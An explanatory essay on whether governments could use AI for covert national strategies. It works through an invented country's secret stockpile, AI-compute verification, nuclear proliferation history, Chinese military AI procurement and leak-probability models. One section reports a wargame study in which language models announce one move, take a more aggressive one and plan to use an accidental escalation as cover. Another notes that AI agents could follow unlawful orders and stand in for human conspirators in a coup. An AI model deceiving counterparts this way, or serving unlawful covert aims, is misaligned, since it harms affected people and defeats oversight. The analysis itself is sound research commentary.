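# Could governments use AI to pursue covert national strategies?

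## What is a covert national strategy, and where would AI come in?

A covert national strategy is a long-term course of action whose aim, scale or preparations a government hides from other states. It may be military, such as readying an army to take a disputed island, or economic, such as buying up the supply of a metal before rivals notice. Advanced AI might do planning work for such a strategy that used to need a large staff. A government might also now want to own many of the computers that run AI while keeping the number secret.

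No government is publicly known to have used AI to plan a covert strategy, gathered the resources unnoticed and then acted. The evidence is indirect and concerns only parts of that process: current military uses of AI, reserves whose size states do not publish, the history of earlier secret weapons programmes, what researchers can find with satellites and trade data, and mathematical models of contests between hiding and searching. The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because most of the secret programmes that came to light are older than modern AI, and any that stayed secret are missing from the record.

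### What a government can hide

A government can hide its aim, its plan, the quantity of its resources or its capability, and it rarely needs to hide all four. If it hides its aim, everyone may know that the country keeps an oil reserve, and even how big it is, while only the cabinet knows that the oil is for a war and not for a bad winter. If it hides its plan, the dates, order of steps and triggers stay secret. If it hides a quantity, outsiders know that the grain stores exist but not how full they are. Hiding a capability is the most ambitious, because outsiders must not know that the country can do the thing at all. Iraq came close to this before 1991, when international inspectors largely missed its extensive nuclear programme, which relied on undeclared sites and foreign purchases (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*).

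A covert national strategy is different from ordinary state secrecy, though people often confuse the two. Governments classify their war plans and leave some reserves out of their statistics, and in most cases no other state has a right to the information. A covert national strategy will include many such secrets, but keeping secrets is poor evidence that a government has such a strategy.

Deniable action, which US law calls covert action, is activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends that its own role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, contrasts this with a clandestine operation, in which the government hides the activity itself. When the CIA orchestrated the overthrow of Iran's government in 1953, everyone in Tehran could see the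 government fall, but the CIA's role was secret. A covert national strategy is usually closer to a clandestine operation that lasts for years, though it may include deniable acts.

Concealment can also break an agreement. The clearest example of such an agreement is the US-Soviet *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), in which each side promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede the other's checks from outside. Neither side had to change its current construction or assembly practices, so a plant that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. Whether a roof violated the treaty could therefore depend on when and why it was built. The promise lasted only as long as the treaty, which the United States left in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

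### Ardovia, an invented case

Ardovia is a hypothetical country of 40 million people. It burns a million barrels of oil a day, imports nearly all of it, and buys all its AI chips (specialised processors for training or running large AI models) abroad. Its government has privately decided to seize a disputed strait in five years' time and expects a blockade in return. To prepare, it wants a stockpile, meaning a store of goods for a future crisis or conflict, of 180 million barrels of oil beyond the reserve it publishes, enough for 180 days. It also wants computing capacity equal to that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Ardovia has signed an agreement that requires members to report every large AI data centre, though in reality states have yet to negotiate one of this kind. It has not agreed to report its oil stocks.

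Its strategy runs through four stages: planning, acquiring, storing and acting.

Planning happens in offices, where officials work out how long the oil would last, which goods would run short and how the neighbours would respond. The traces it leaves are documents, messages and people who know about it. If the officials put their questions to a foreign company's AI model, some of the traces would be on that company's servers. For example, the American developer Anthropic retains data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. A spy or an intercepted message can expose this stage, but a satellite photograph almost certainly can't.

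Acquiring the oil and chips involves outsiders. A very large tanker carries about two million barrels, so Ardovia needs about 90 extra cargoes, one every twelve days for three years, which would raise its oil imports by about 16 per cent. Each cargo involves a seller, an insurer and a ship whose position can be tracked, and the exporting countries keep their own figures. Analysts can estimate how much oil enters Ardovia's supply, subtract what they know it uses or exports, and suspect that the rest is in storage. This is called a material balance. The chips are far less bulky than the oil, but they come from a few makers, who know their customers.

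Storage lasts for years, which gives searchers many chances to find the stockpile. Oil needs tanks or caverns. Chips are easy to hide in crates, but they sit unused there while newer models surpass them. Running them requires a building with a large power supply and cooling.

A covert strategy loses most of its secrecy once the government acts on it. Others can see ships leave port and reservists being called up, though Ardovia might open with a cyberattack on a rival's harbour and deny having launched it. By then, what matters is how much warning the other side has had.

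Ardovia's strategy combines ordinary secrecy about its extra oil, an unreported data centre that breaks an agreement, and a deniable cyberattack. Some stages are much easier to detect than others, as in nuclear weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog point out that enriching uranium or separating plutonium produces detectable emissions or requires large, visible facilities, whereas a weapon's final assembly can happen in a small laboratory. Inspectors have therefore long concentrated on the production of the material. The equivalent for Ardovia would be to watch the tankers and power lines, and to accept that its aim may stay hidden.

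### AI as the tool and AI as the hidden resource

Ardovia can use AI to help write its plan, and it is also hoarding AI hardware. These two activities pose very different problems for secrecy because of how the technology works.

To train a large AI model, a developer runs software that processes huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the connections in a network of simple processing units until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, estimates that the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Running the finished model to answer a request, called inference, takes far less computing. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates about 10²⁶ calculations for a recent leading training run and roughly 10¹⁴ for one chatbot reply. By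 those figures, one training run takes as much computing as about a trillion replies, and companies use many times more computing on experiments and dead ends than on the final run.

The chips sit in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them, counts nearby buildings as one AI data centre if they have specialised AI hardware and share an owner or operator. The buildings are usually less than 10 kilometres apart. The biggest data centres draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site as the largest it tracks, at about 1,037 megawatts for the computing hardware alone, while San Diego averages about 800. Ardovia's 100,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the world record in September 2024. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record had been doubling every seven months.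 At that pace it would be above a million by now, so Ardovia's stock is sizeable but far from the largest.

Keeping AI as a hidden resource therefore means hiding an industrial plant. To use AI only as a tool, Ardovia's planners could run an existing model on a tiny fraction of those chips, and any agreement that works by counting chips would probably miss this use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit their proposals to "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. They accept that this leaves a gap and that a powerful model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous.

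The tool's usefulness depends on AI agents, which break a task into steps, use software and check results with limited human oversight. They have become much stronger in 2026. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand subordinate agents. It scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, up from 17.9 per cent for the previous version. In August a team of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote none of the mathematics.

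A proof checker can confirm every line of a proof, though, while no comparable tool can check a plan to survive a blockade. Results on the best-known measure of agents, the "time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, may not carry over to such planning either. The time horizon is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR, which evaluates AI models, warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, that those tasks are mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that agents do worse on messier work. National planning is among the messiest kinds of work. These scores also don't measure what agents can already do for military and economic planners.

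### How other states would look

States watch each other from outside with their own satellites, radars and electronic eavesdropping, which arms-control treaties call "national technical means". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, complained in the 1980s that negotiators had defined trivial items in detail but had never defined this term, which left each side to interpret it.

Anyone can do some of the same work with open-source intelligence, which draws conclusions from public material such as tenders, permits, trade data and commercial satellite images. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, estimate the capacity of data centres by starting with announcements and news, then studying satellite images and permits. When they don't know how many chips a site has, they infer its power from the visible cooling equipment. They think their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth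 about 80 per cent of the time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, across 86 sites, by September 2026. But many of the owners announce their sites, and smaller sites are harder to find, so this coverage is weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a government that is trying to hide.

Collecting such information is called monitoring, and judging from it whether a state is keeping an agreement is called verification. The US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 guide for legislators, divides the process into five parts: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. In Ardovia's case, the agreement sets the size above which a member must report a data centre. A satellite photographs a new building with large cooling units. Analysts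 compare the image with power and trade records and conclude that the site probably holds undeclared capacity, which means chips or data centres that a state has not reported even though an agreement requires it to. Political leaders decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation, and then how to respond.

Cases get stuck at those last two steps. The Congressional Research Service calls evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process" because some uncertainty nearly always remains after the analysis. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, likewise treats diplomatic skill as a requirement alongside technical expertise. The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident, even if not certain, that it would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, Ardovia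 could have a few hundred unreported chips go undetected and the agreement would still count as working.

### Hedging, hiding and sprinting

The best record of states secretly preparing something large comes from nuclear weapons. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) identifies four strategies among states that sought the bomb. A hedging state builds up the technology, often under a lawful civilian programme, and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A hiding state pursues the weapon in secret and hopes to reveal a finished arsenal. A sprinting state races for it openly. A state using sheltered pursuit depends on a major power that tolerates or protects the effort, as the United States did for Israel and Pakistan.

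The categories carry over to Ardovia fairly well. As described, Ardovia is hiding. It could instead hedge by building a large oil reserve and a declared data centre, both with respectable commercial reasons, and putting off a decision about the strait. Intelligence services have trouble with hedging because there may be no plan to discover. States also switch strategies. Allison and Herzog expect a hedging state to drift into hiding when detection weakens, and a hiding state to sprint when it fears exposure.

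Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, a review of Narang's later book of that name, reports that ten states tried to build the bomb in secret and that only South Africa succeeded. One in ten is the closest figure available to a base rate for how often hiding succeeds in general, before considering the evidence in a particular case. It is shaky because ten cases are few, the count would miss any programme that ended early without anyone noticing, and a state can fail to build a bomb for reasons unrelated to being caught.

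Ardovia's stockpile is probably easier to explain away than a nuclear weapons programme. Few countries have an innocent reason to run a secret enrichment plant, so finding one is strong evidence, but many have innocent reasons to buy more oil or chips. An analyst who treats every unexplained purchase as preparation for war will raise many false alarms, while one who waits for an unmistakable sign may not get it until the ships leave port.

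## What secret military and economic planning can AI do now?

Before Ardovia buys its first extra barrel, its officials have to gather information, generate options, work out how rivals would respond, divide up the country's resources and revise the plan as things change. Current AI is clearly useful for the first two. It can also play a rival in a simulated crisis, though nobody knows how closely it resembles a real government. There is little public evidence on how well it divides up resources, and most of the evidence on revising plans shows it failing. No publicly known test covers a whole national plan, secret or not.

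### Gathering information

Much of what outsiders know about governments' use of AI comes from what armed forces have tried to buy. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes tenders, which invite companies to bid for work. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from January 2023 to December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, and a language model to translate them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

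The 9,000 include virtual-reality platforms and factory robots, so the number related to planning is much smaller. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count them by purpose because many were vague or covered several tasks.

Probasco and colleagues found two main aims in the PLA's tenders for command and planning. The PLA wants software that uses news, social media and business data to forecast unrest, political tension and natural disasters. It also wants help allocating resources, setting military objectives and coordinating forces on land, at sea and in the air. At least one tender was for a tool to help commanders plan responses to major events at home and abroad, which is close to what Ardovia's officials would want. The PLA doubts its officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues think it hopes to make up for this with software.

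Much of this work is reading, translating and summarising, which suits language models. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, pull out key information, answer questions, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Recorded Future (2025), a security company that studied Chinese military patents, judged it very likely that the PLA and its suppliers had already built intelligence tools from Chinese and foreign models, including some from Meta and OpenAI.

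With such tools, a small team in Ardovia could read every neighbour's budget, port notices and parliamentary debates. It would still not know what the neighbours keep secret, such as whether they would really enforce a blockade.

### From a tender to a working system

A tender is good evidence of what a buyer wanted, but a company still has to win the contract, build the system and satisfy its users, and there is less public information about each successive step. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the tenders had produced anything usable. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often three to six months, so many of the projects were probably experiments. The researchers saw no classified documents. Others will struggle to check their work because the tenders are no longer online and the report leaves out references to individual ones.

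CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* also covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, which record contracts won by 1,560 organisations. There is about one award notice for every three tenders, but this isn't a success rate, because the awards and tenders don't necessarily match and the PLA may not publish every award.

For *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Cheung and Lau searched a PLA procurement platform and read articles by Chinese military researchers. Over six months, they found dozens of procurement documents in which buyers explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. The platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share, although buyers can request a language model without naming one. Private companies won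 most of the contracts. Some systems had reached the pilot stage, and Cheung and Lau describe adoption as still early. Reuters reporters also looked for such tenders and saw a dozen, but could not verify all the ones Jamestown had seen, according to their October 2025 story in the Taipei Times.

FDD (2025), another Washington think tank, quotes the state-run *Guangming Daily* praising DeepSeek's "increasingly crucial role" in the PLA's adoption of AI. But some of the military researchers Cheung and Lau cite complain that DeepSeek's large R1 model won't fit on small drones and vehicles, and that the more compact V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. They also say the tests used too few cases. These complaints probably deserve more weight than the praise, because they come from people who would have to rely on the systems.

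Hardware requests can also be small. McFaul and Bresnick found a PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Ardovia plans to stockpile about 6,000 times as many.

In the United States, there is fairly good evidence that the military uses AI on secret networks, but very little about how well the AI plans. The news site The Intercept sued for documents on the military's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense signed deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that included combat, logistics, intelligence and automated decision-making. Those prototypes became the basis for tools that now run on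 the department's classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out publicly. The contracts don't show which operations have used the tools, though reporters have linked Anthropic's Claude to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro.

American agencies will also get more computing of this kind. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Leidos, a defence contractor, announced a joint project in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). CoreWeave will run its platform inside the sealed facilities where officials store and analyse secret intelligence, and Leidos will handle security and official approval. The announcement doesn't show that any of this is running yet.

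The arrangement lets officials give a model their real war plans without sending them to an ordinary commercial server. Ardovia has no large AI companies of its own, but it could download an openly released model, such as one of DeepSeek's, and run it on government machines. It would not have the engineers that the Pentagon's suppliers provide.

### Generating options

According to a much-repeated claim, a Chinese AI system can produce 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that takes people 48 hours. The earliest traceable report, GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), was published on 15 May and cites the website of Xi'an Technological University. It says a team under Professor Fu Yanfang automatically generated scenarios for military simulations. Global Times' *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025) used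 similar words a day later. Defensemirror.com's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) quotes a release from the team, but also says DeepSeek could "simulate" the 10,000 scenarios. By October, Reuters was reporting that the system assessed the scenarios, though it said it could not verify the claim.

Generating a scenario is very different from assessing it. A scenario is a starting situation: the terrain, the forces on each side and the events that start the conflict. To assess it, a planner has to play it forward, see who does well and work out why. The claimed speed of about 208 scenarios a second is easy to believe if the software is filling in variables.

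Ardovia's planners could get the same 10,000 scenarios from a spreadsheet by combining ten possible start dates for a blockade, ten figures for how many tankers slip through, ten winter temperatures and ten levels of help from allies. The number of scenarios therefore doesn't show how much AI helps. A language model could save real work by adding stranger possibilities, such as a strike at the only port that can unload the largest ships, and by writing each case in the form that a simulator needs.

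The comparison with people is also odd, because a staff would have to finish a scenario every 17 seconds, without sleeping, to produce 10,000 in 48 hours. Perhaps the 48 hours was the time for a single scenario, which the first report's wording allows. None of the reports describes a test of whether the scenarios were realistic or helped commanders make better plans.

### Simulating an opponent

A plan to seize a strait depends on guesses about what the other side will do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total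 of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no stated deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

On every turn, a model assesses the situation, its own judgement and the rival's honesty. It then predicts the rival's next move. Finally, it announces an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. The actions come from a ladder of 30 options. Complete surrender is worth −95 points, a formal protest 3, a full-scale conventional assault 80, a limited nuclear strike 450 and a nuclear attack on the capital and other cities 1,000. The models receive descriptions of the options but not the point values.

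Both sides choose at the same time, then each learns what the other did. The side that acted more aggressively generally gains territory, and a side that leads by five points on the territory scale wins outright. Actions at the nuclear level carry a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which pushes the action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knows it was accidental.

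Payne counted a signal and an action as a match if they were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action more aggressive | Action less aggressive | Average error in predicting the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 97 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 85 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 149 points |

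Payne puts the overall rate at about 70 per cent, but the three figures average nearer 66. Claude matched its signal 84 per cent of the time when its action was below 200 points, but only 27 per cent of the time between 200 and 500 points. In 70 per cent of cases in that higher range, it acted more aggressively than it had announced. Payne concludes that Claude built up trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

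Part of this pattern probably comes from how Payne measured it. The lowest rungs of the ladder are close together, so a model that announces a formal protest (3 points) and then sends troops across the border (50 points) still counts as honest. From 175 to 950 points, the rungs are at least 75 points apart, and a difference of one rung counts as a mismatch. The most aggressive actions also have few rungs above them, so when one of them differs from its signal, the action is almost certain to be the more aggressive of the two.

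Accidents also make the figures harder to interpret. In Payne's main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, the model signalled 725 points on turn 19 and chose 725, but an accident raised the recorded action to 1,000. If the match rates also use recorded actions, some of the apparent deception was accidental.

It is also unclear how much a false signal could achieve. In Payne's detailed description, rivals see a signal only on the following turn, but another passage describes signals as communication within the turn. If the detailed description is right, a false signal cannot mislead the rival about the move it accompanies and can only affect the model's reputation.

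The models' private reasoning is better evidence. In one game, Claude noted that its rival didn't know an earlier escalation had been accidental, and that this might provide cover for a deliberate one. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. Nobody had told the models to deceive, although having them choose an announcement and an action separately suggests the idea. So these models could work out what a rival believed and plan to exploit it.

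That is still far from running a covert national strategy. Payne's games test bluffing rather than the concealment that Ardovia's strategy mainly depends on. Each action in the games becomes visible at the end of the turn, and players don't have to hide a stockpile, evade spies, or maintain a consistent cover story for five years.

The models were strikingly aggressive as stand-ins for real leaders. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. The ladder has eight options for giving ground, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. Real leaders sometimes give ground, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. The models' aggression is partly due to the rules, which reward whoever acts more aggressively. But Payne also cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive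 than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. If Ardovia's planners let a model play their neighbour, they might prepare for an opponent who never backs down and overlook deals that a real one would accept.

The models predicted each other's actions fairly well. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of its rival's action 66 per cent of the time. Its average error was 85 points, which is nearly the gap between a formal protest and all-out conventional war, but smaller than most of the steps between nuclear options.

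Payne ran only twenty-one games, and he gives the number of comeback victories as eight in one place and twelve in another. Newer models have come out since, and he leaves open whether they would show the same patterns as the three he tested. The results are stronger evidence that a language model can reason about deception than of what any current model would do.

### Revising the plan

A five-year plan will need changes, for instance when a supplier closes or a neighbour buys new submarines. Payne's games also offer some evidence on how well AI adapts its plans, most of it discouraging. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often identified that its position was getting worse but kept to its restrained course, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, sometimes with a late nuclear escalation that its rival had rated unlikely.

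Those rivals could see GPT-5.2's recent signals and actions but misread them. In one game, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, then lost when GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy its cities. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it still predicted a milder action, and GPT-5.2 carried out the strike.

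People make this mistake too. A planner should worry more about how much GPT-5.2's behaviour changed between games with and without deadlines. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines. Still, a model's advice may depend on how an official describes the problem. A government can catch such errors if many experts see the plan and argue about it, but that is too risky for Ardovia because each extra reader might leak the plan.

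### Allocating resources

The oldest use of computers in planning is to divide up known resources. If officials can list their supplies, needs and limits as numbers, linear programming, a method from the 1940s, will find the best division. Modern AI can help set up the problem by extracting those numbers from contracts, reports and emails. The PLA has sought this kind of help in its tenders, but no public results show how well the AI performs.

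It is hard to get the right numbers. Ardovia's 180 million barrels would last 180 days at the present rate of use, or 225 days if the country used 20 per cent less. But officials would have to know who can manage with 20 per cent less. A bus company could perhaps merge some routes. A glassworks may have to keep its furnace hot day and night, because the furnace can crack if it cools. The ministry mostly doesn't know these things, though the managers of each business do.

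The best-known argument against central planning comes from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. His 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argued that the facts a planner needs never exist in one place. They are scattered among millions of people, they change from day to day, and many are too local to show up in statistics. Market prices let people act on these facts without anyone having to collect them. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage. A planner who doesn't use prices has to find out some other way who could do without tin.

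Faster computers solve only part of this problem. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist on the other side of the debate, wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. He may have been right, but planners would still have needed accurate figures to put into the equations.

AI gives planners a stronger reply to Hayek, because it can help to collect knowledge as well as process it. Firms now record almost everything they do in invoices, sensor readings and messages, and a language model can read material that no statistician would have had time for. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can turn into data the know-how that used to stay with people on the spot, and that this could favour more centralised decisions.

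Two parts of the problem would remain. First, some knowledge doesn't exist until people need it. The manager of the glassworks may discover how to save fuel only after the price has tripled, so there is no earlier record for a model to read. Second, firms have reasons to mislead a planner. Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce to get easier targets. An AI system could catch many lies about the past by comparing a firm's reports with its electricity meter, but the firm's claims about what it could do in a future blockade are much harder to check.

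A secret plan starts with worse information than an open one and gets less help. To learn how the glassworks would cope with six months of blockade, Ardovia's officials would have to ask, which would reveal what they were thinking about. If they asked thousands of firms, foreign owners, banks and suppliers would soon hear of it. AI would let officials learn much more from the tax, customs and electricity records the government already holds, but those records describe an economy at peace. Ardovia also can't tell firms to prepare, so they won't look for other suppliers or redesign their furnaces.

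The government could avoid some of these problems by announcing a programme to prepare the country for supply shocks. It could then ask firms detailed questions and keep only its aim secret. In Narang's terms, that would be closer to hedging than to hiding. But its neighbours would learn roughly how much it was storing and might start to prepare as well.

How much Hayek's objection matters depends on what Ardovia wants to plan. Officials need a few dozen figures on consumption, shipping and storage to fill an oil reserve, and most are already on file. Running a whole economy under blockade requires knowledge from nearly every firm in the country. AI makes the first kind of secret plan easier to draw up, but it helps much less with the second, at least until the blockade begins and the government can question firms openly.

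## Does AI make a government's secrets easier to keep?

Ardovia's officials can't question thousands of firms about a blockade, because somebody would talk. Their own colleagues pose the same risk. Without AI, planning to seize the strait might take several hundred analysts, translators and logistics officers, and any of them could sell the plan to a neighbouring country, give it to a journalist or leave a copy on a train. If AI does most of their work, far fewer people have to know about the plan.

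Much of the writing on this argument is about coups. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their best models internally, points out that a traditional coup requires many conspirators, but a small group with very advanced AI might manage without them. Forethought, a research organisation, adds that AI workers could replace people who go on strike against a new regime, and could even replace the regime's loyal supporters. Like a traditional coup, a covert national strategy depends on many people, some of whom might not approve.

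Disapproval is one reason people leak. An article in Lawfare, a US legal publication, notes that the president's subordinates have their own political and moral views, that the law protects them if they refuse to break it, and that a later government might prosecute them if they comply. *Law-Following AI* warns that government AI agents could be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders, unless their designers build them to obey the law. So AI could reduce the number of people who know a secret and replace some of those most likely to object to it. How much this helps a government keep secrets depends on how often people leak.

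### A model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model to test conspiracy theories such as the faked moon landing. For a group whose size stays constant, the formula is:

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the probability that a leak has exposed the secret after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that a given person among them gives it away in any one year, by accident or on purpose. Exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.

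The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all N do is (1 − p)^N. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one person leaks during the year. Grimes treats the result as a yearly rate of exposure and multiplies it by the number of years. The exponential of minus this product is the chance that the secret survives the whole period. The model assumes that people leak independently of each other and that one leak is enough to expose the secret. It leaves out discovery by outsiders, so satellites and spies add to the risk it calculates.

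If 10,000 people know a secret and p is 4 in a million, close to Grimes's lowest estimate, the chance of a leak in any one year is about 3.9 per cent, and L over ten years is about 32 per cent. The table also gives results for a group of 500 and for a value of p ten times higher.

| People who know | Exposure in ten years, p = 4 in a million | Exposure in ten years, p = 40 in a million |
|---|---|---|
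| 10,000 | 32% | 96% |
| 500 | 2% | 18% |

Cutting the group from 10,000 people to 500 greatly lowers the risk in both columns. But a government can't observe p, so it wouldn't know whether the risk with 500 people was one in fifty or nearly one in five.

The formula is inaccurate for very large groups. Its yearly rate cannot exceed one, so it gives even a secret known to everyone on Earth a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. The error is small for the groups in the table.

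Grimes made a more serious mistake with groups that change size. His original formula multiplied the elapsed time by the leak rate for the group's current size, so the probability that a secret had already come out could fall as the conspirators died. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that this is absurd because nobody can make an exposed conspiracy secret again. In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the multiplication with an integral, which adds up the risk over time as the group grows or shrinks. The results for groups of constant size stayed the same.

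The correction matters for a government that brings in AI partway through a secret plan. If Ardovia told 10,000 officials about the strait and later replaced 9,500 of them with software, its risk wouldn't drop to the figure for 500. The risk from the earlier years would already have accumulated, and the dismissed officials would still know the plan and might be angry. Grimes expects that removing conspirators quickly would spread panic among the rest and raise p. AI therefore protects a secret mainly when it is used early enough that fewer people ever have to learn it.

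### Where the leak rate comes from

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed in 2013 after about six years. The agency had 30,000 staff. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. Grimes used a staff of 6,700. The third was the FBI's unsound forensic work, with 500 staff and six years between the first internal warnings and exposure. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal broke, and solved for p. He got 4.09 in a million for PRISM, 4.20 in a million for Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI.

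The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. To keep the risk of exposure below 5 per cent for five years, a government could tell about 2,500 people at the lowest estimate, but only 42 at the highest. In Ardovia, 2,500 people could staff a ministry, while 42 would barely cover the cabinet and senior generals.

The headcounts are also much too large. Robbins objects that the NSA figure includes the agency's entire staff, when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people were involved. If 300 people knew about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher. Grimes overcounted deliberately to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. But the table combines his lowest p with a count of people who really know a secret, so its figure of 2 per cent for 500 people is probably too low.

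Another bias works in the opposite direction, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that didn't. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) argues that such a sample can't show how long secrets usually last. Grimes accepts that it may overstate p but thinks his high estimates of the number of people involved more than offset this. He may be right, but there is no obvious way to check.

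People don't leak independently, either. They share a boss, a cause and a fear of the police, so whole groups are loyal or disloyal together. Suppose half of all groups of 10,000 never leak and the other half leak at twice the usual rate, so that the average p stays the same. The chance of exposure within ten years then falls only from 32 to 27 per cent at the lower value of p, but from 96 to 50 per cent at the higher one. A few very loyal organisations could therefore keep large secrets for a long time, even if the average official is indiscreet.

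A single leak may also achieve nothing. Hagen points out that the AT&T technician Mark Klein and the NSA employees Bill Binney and Thomas Drake had all revealed parts of the agency's surveillance, but it became an acknowledged fact only after Snowden brought proof. Similarly, a neighbour that hears a rumour about Ardovia's strait might do nothing until somebody produces a document.

Most importantly for Ardovia, a secret only has to last until the plan succeeds, a point Hagen takes from the philosopher David Coady. Ardovia needs five years to take the strait, not ten. If 10,000 people know the secret, the shorter period cuts the risk of exposure from 32 to 18 per cent at the lower p, and from 96 to 81 per cent at the higher.

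### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a hard test for the model because so many people worked on it for so long. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. Over the next two years its leaders created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed the weapons in secret. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, counts 52 sites and estimates that the system employed at least 50,000 people at its height. Real civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director, put the staff at about 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

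The secret held for about fifteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989. For 50,000 people over fifteen years, Grimes's formula gives a 93 per cent chance of exposure at the lower p. The staff would have grown over time, though. If it grew steadily from nothing to 50,000, the corrected formula gives a 75 per cent chance of exposure, which leaves a one-in-four chance of keeping the secret. At the higher p, a constant group of 50,000 would have had less than one chance in 400,000 of keeping it that long.

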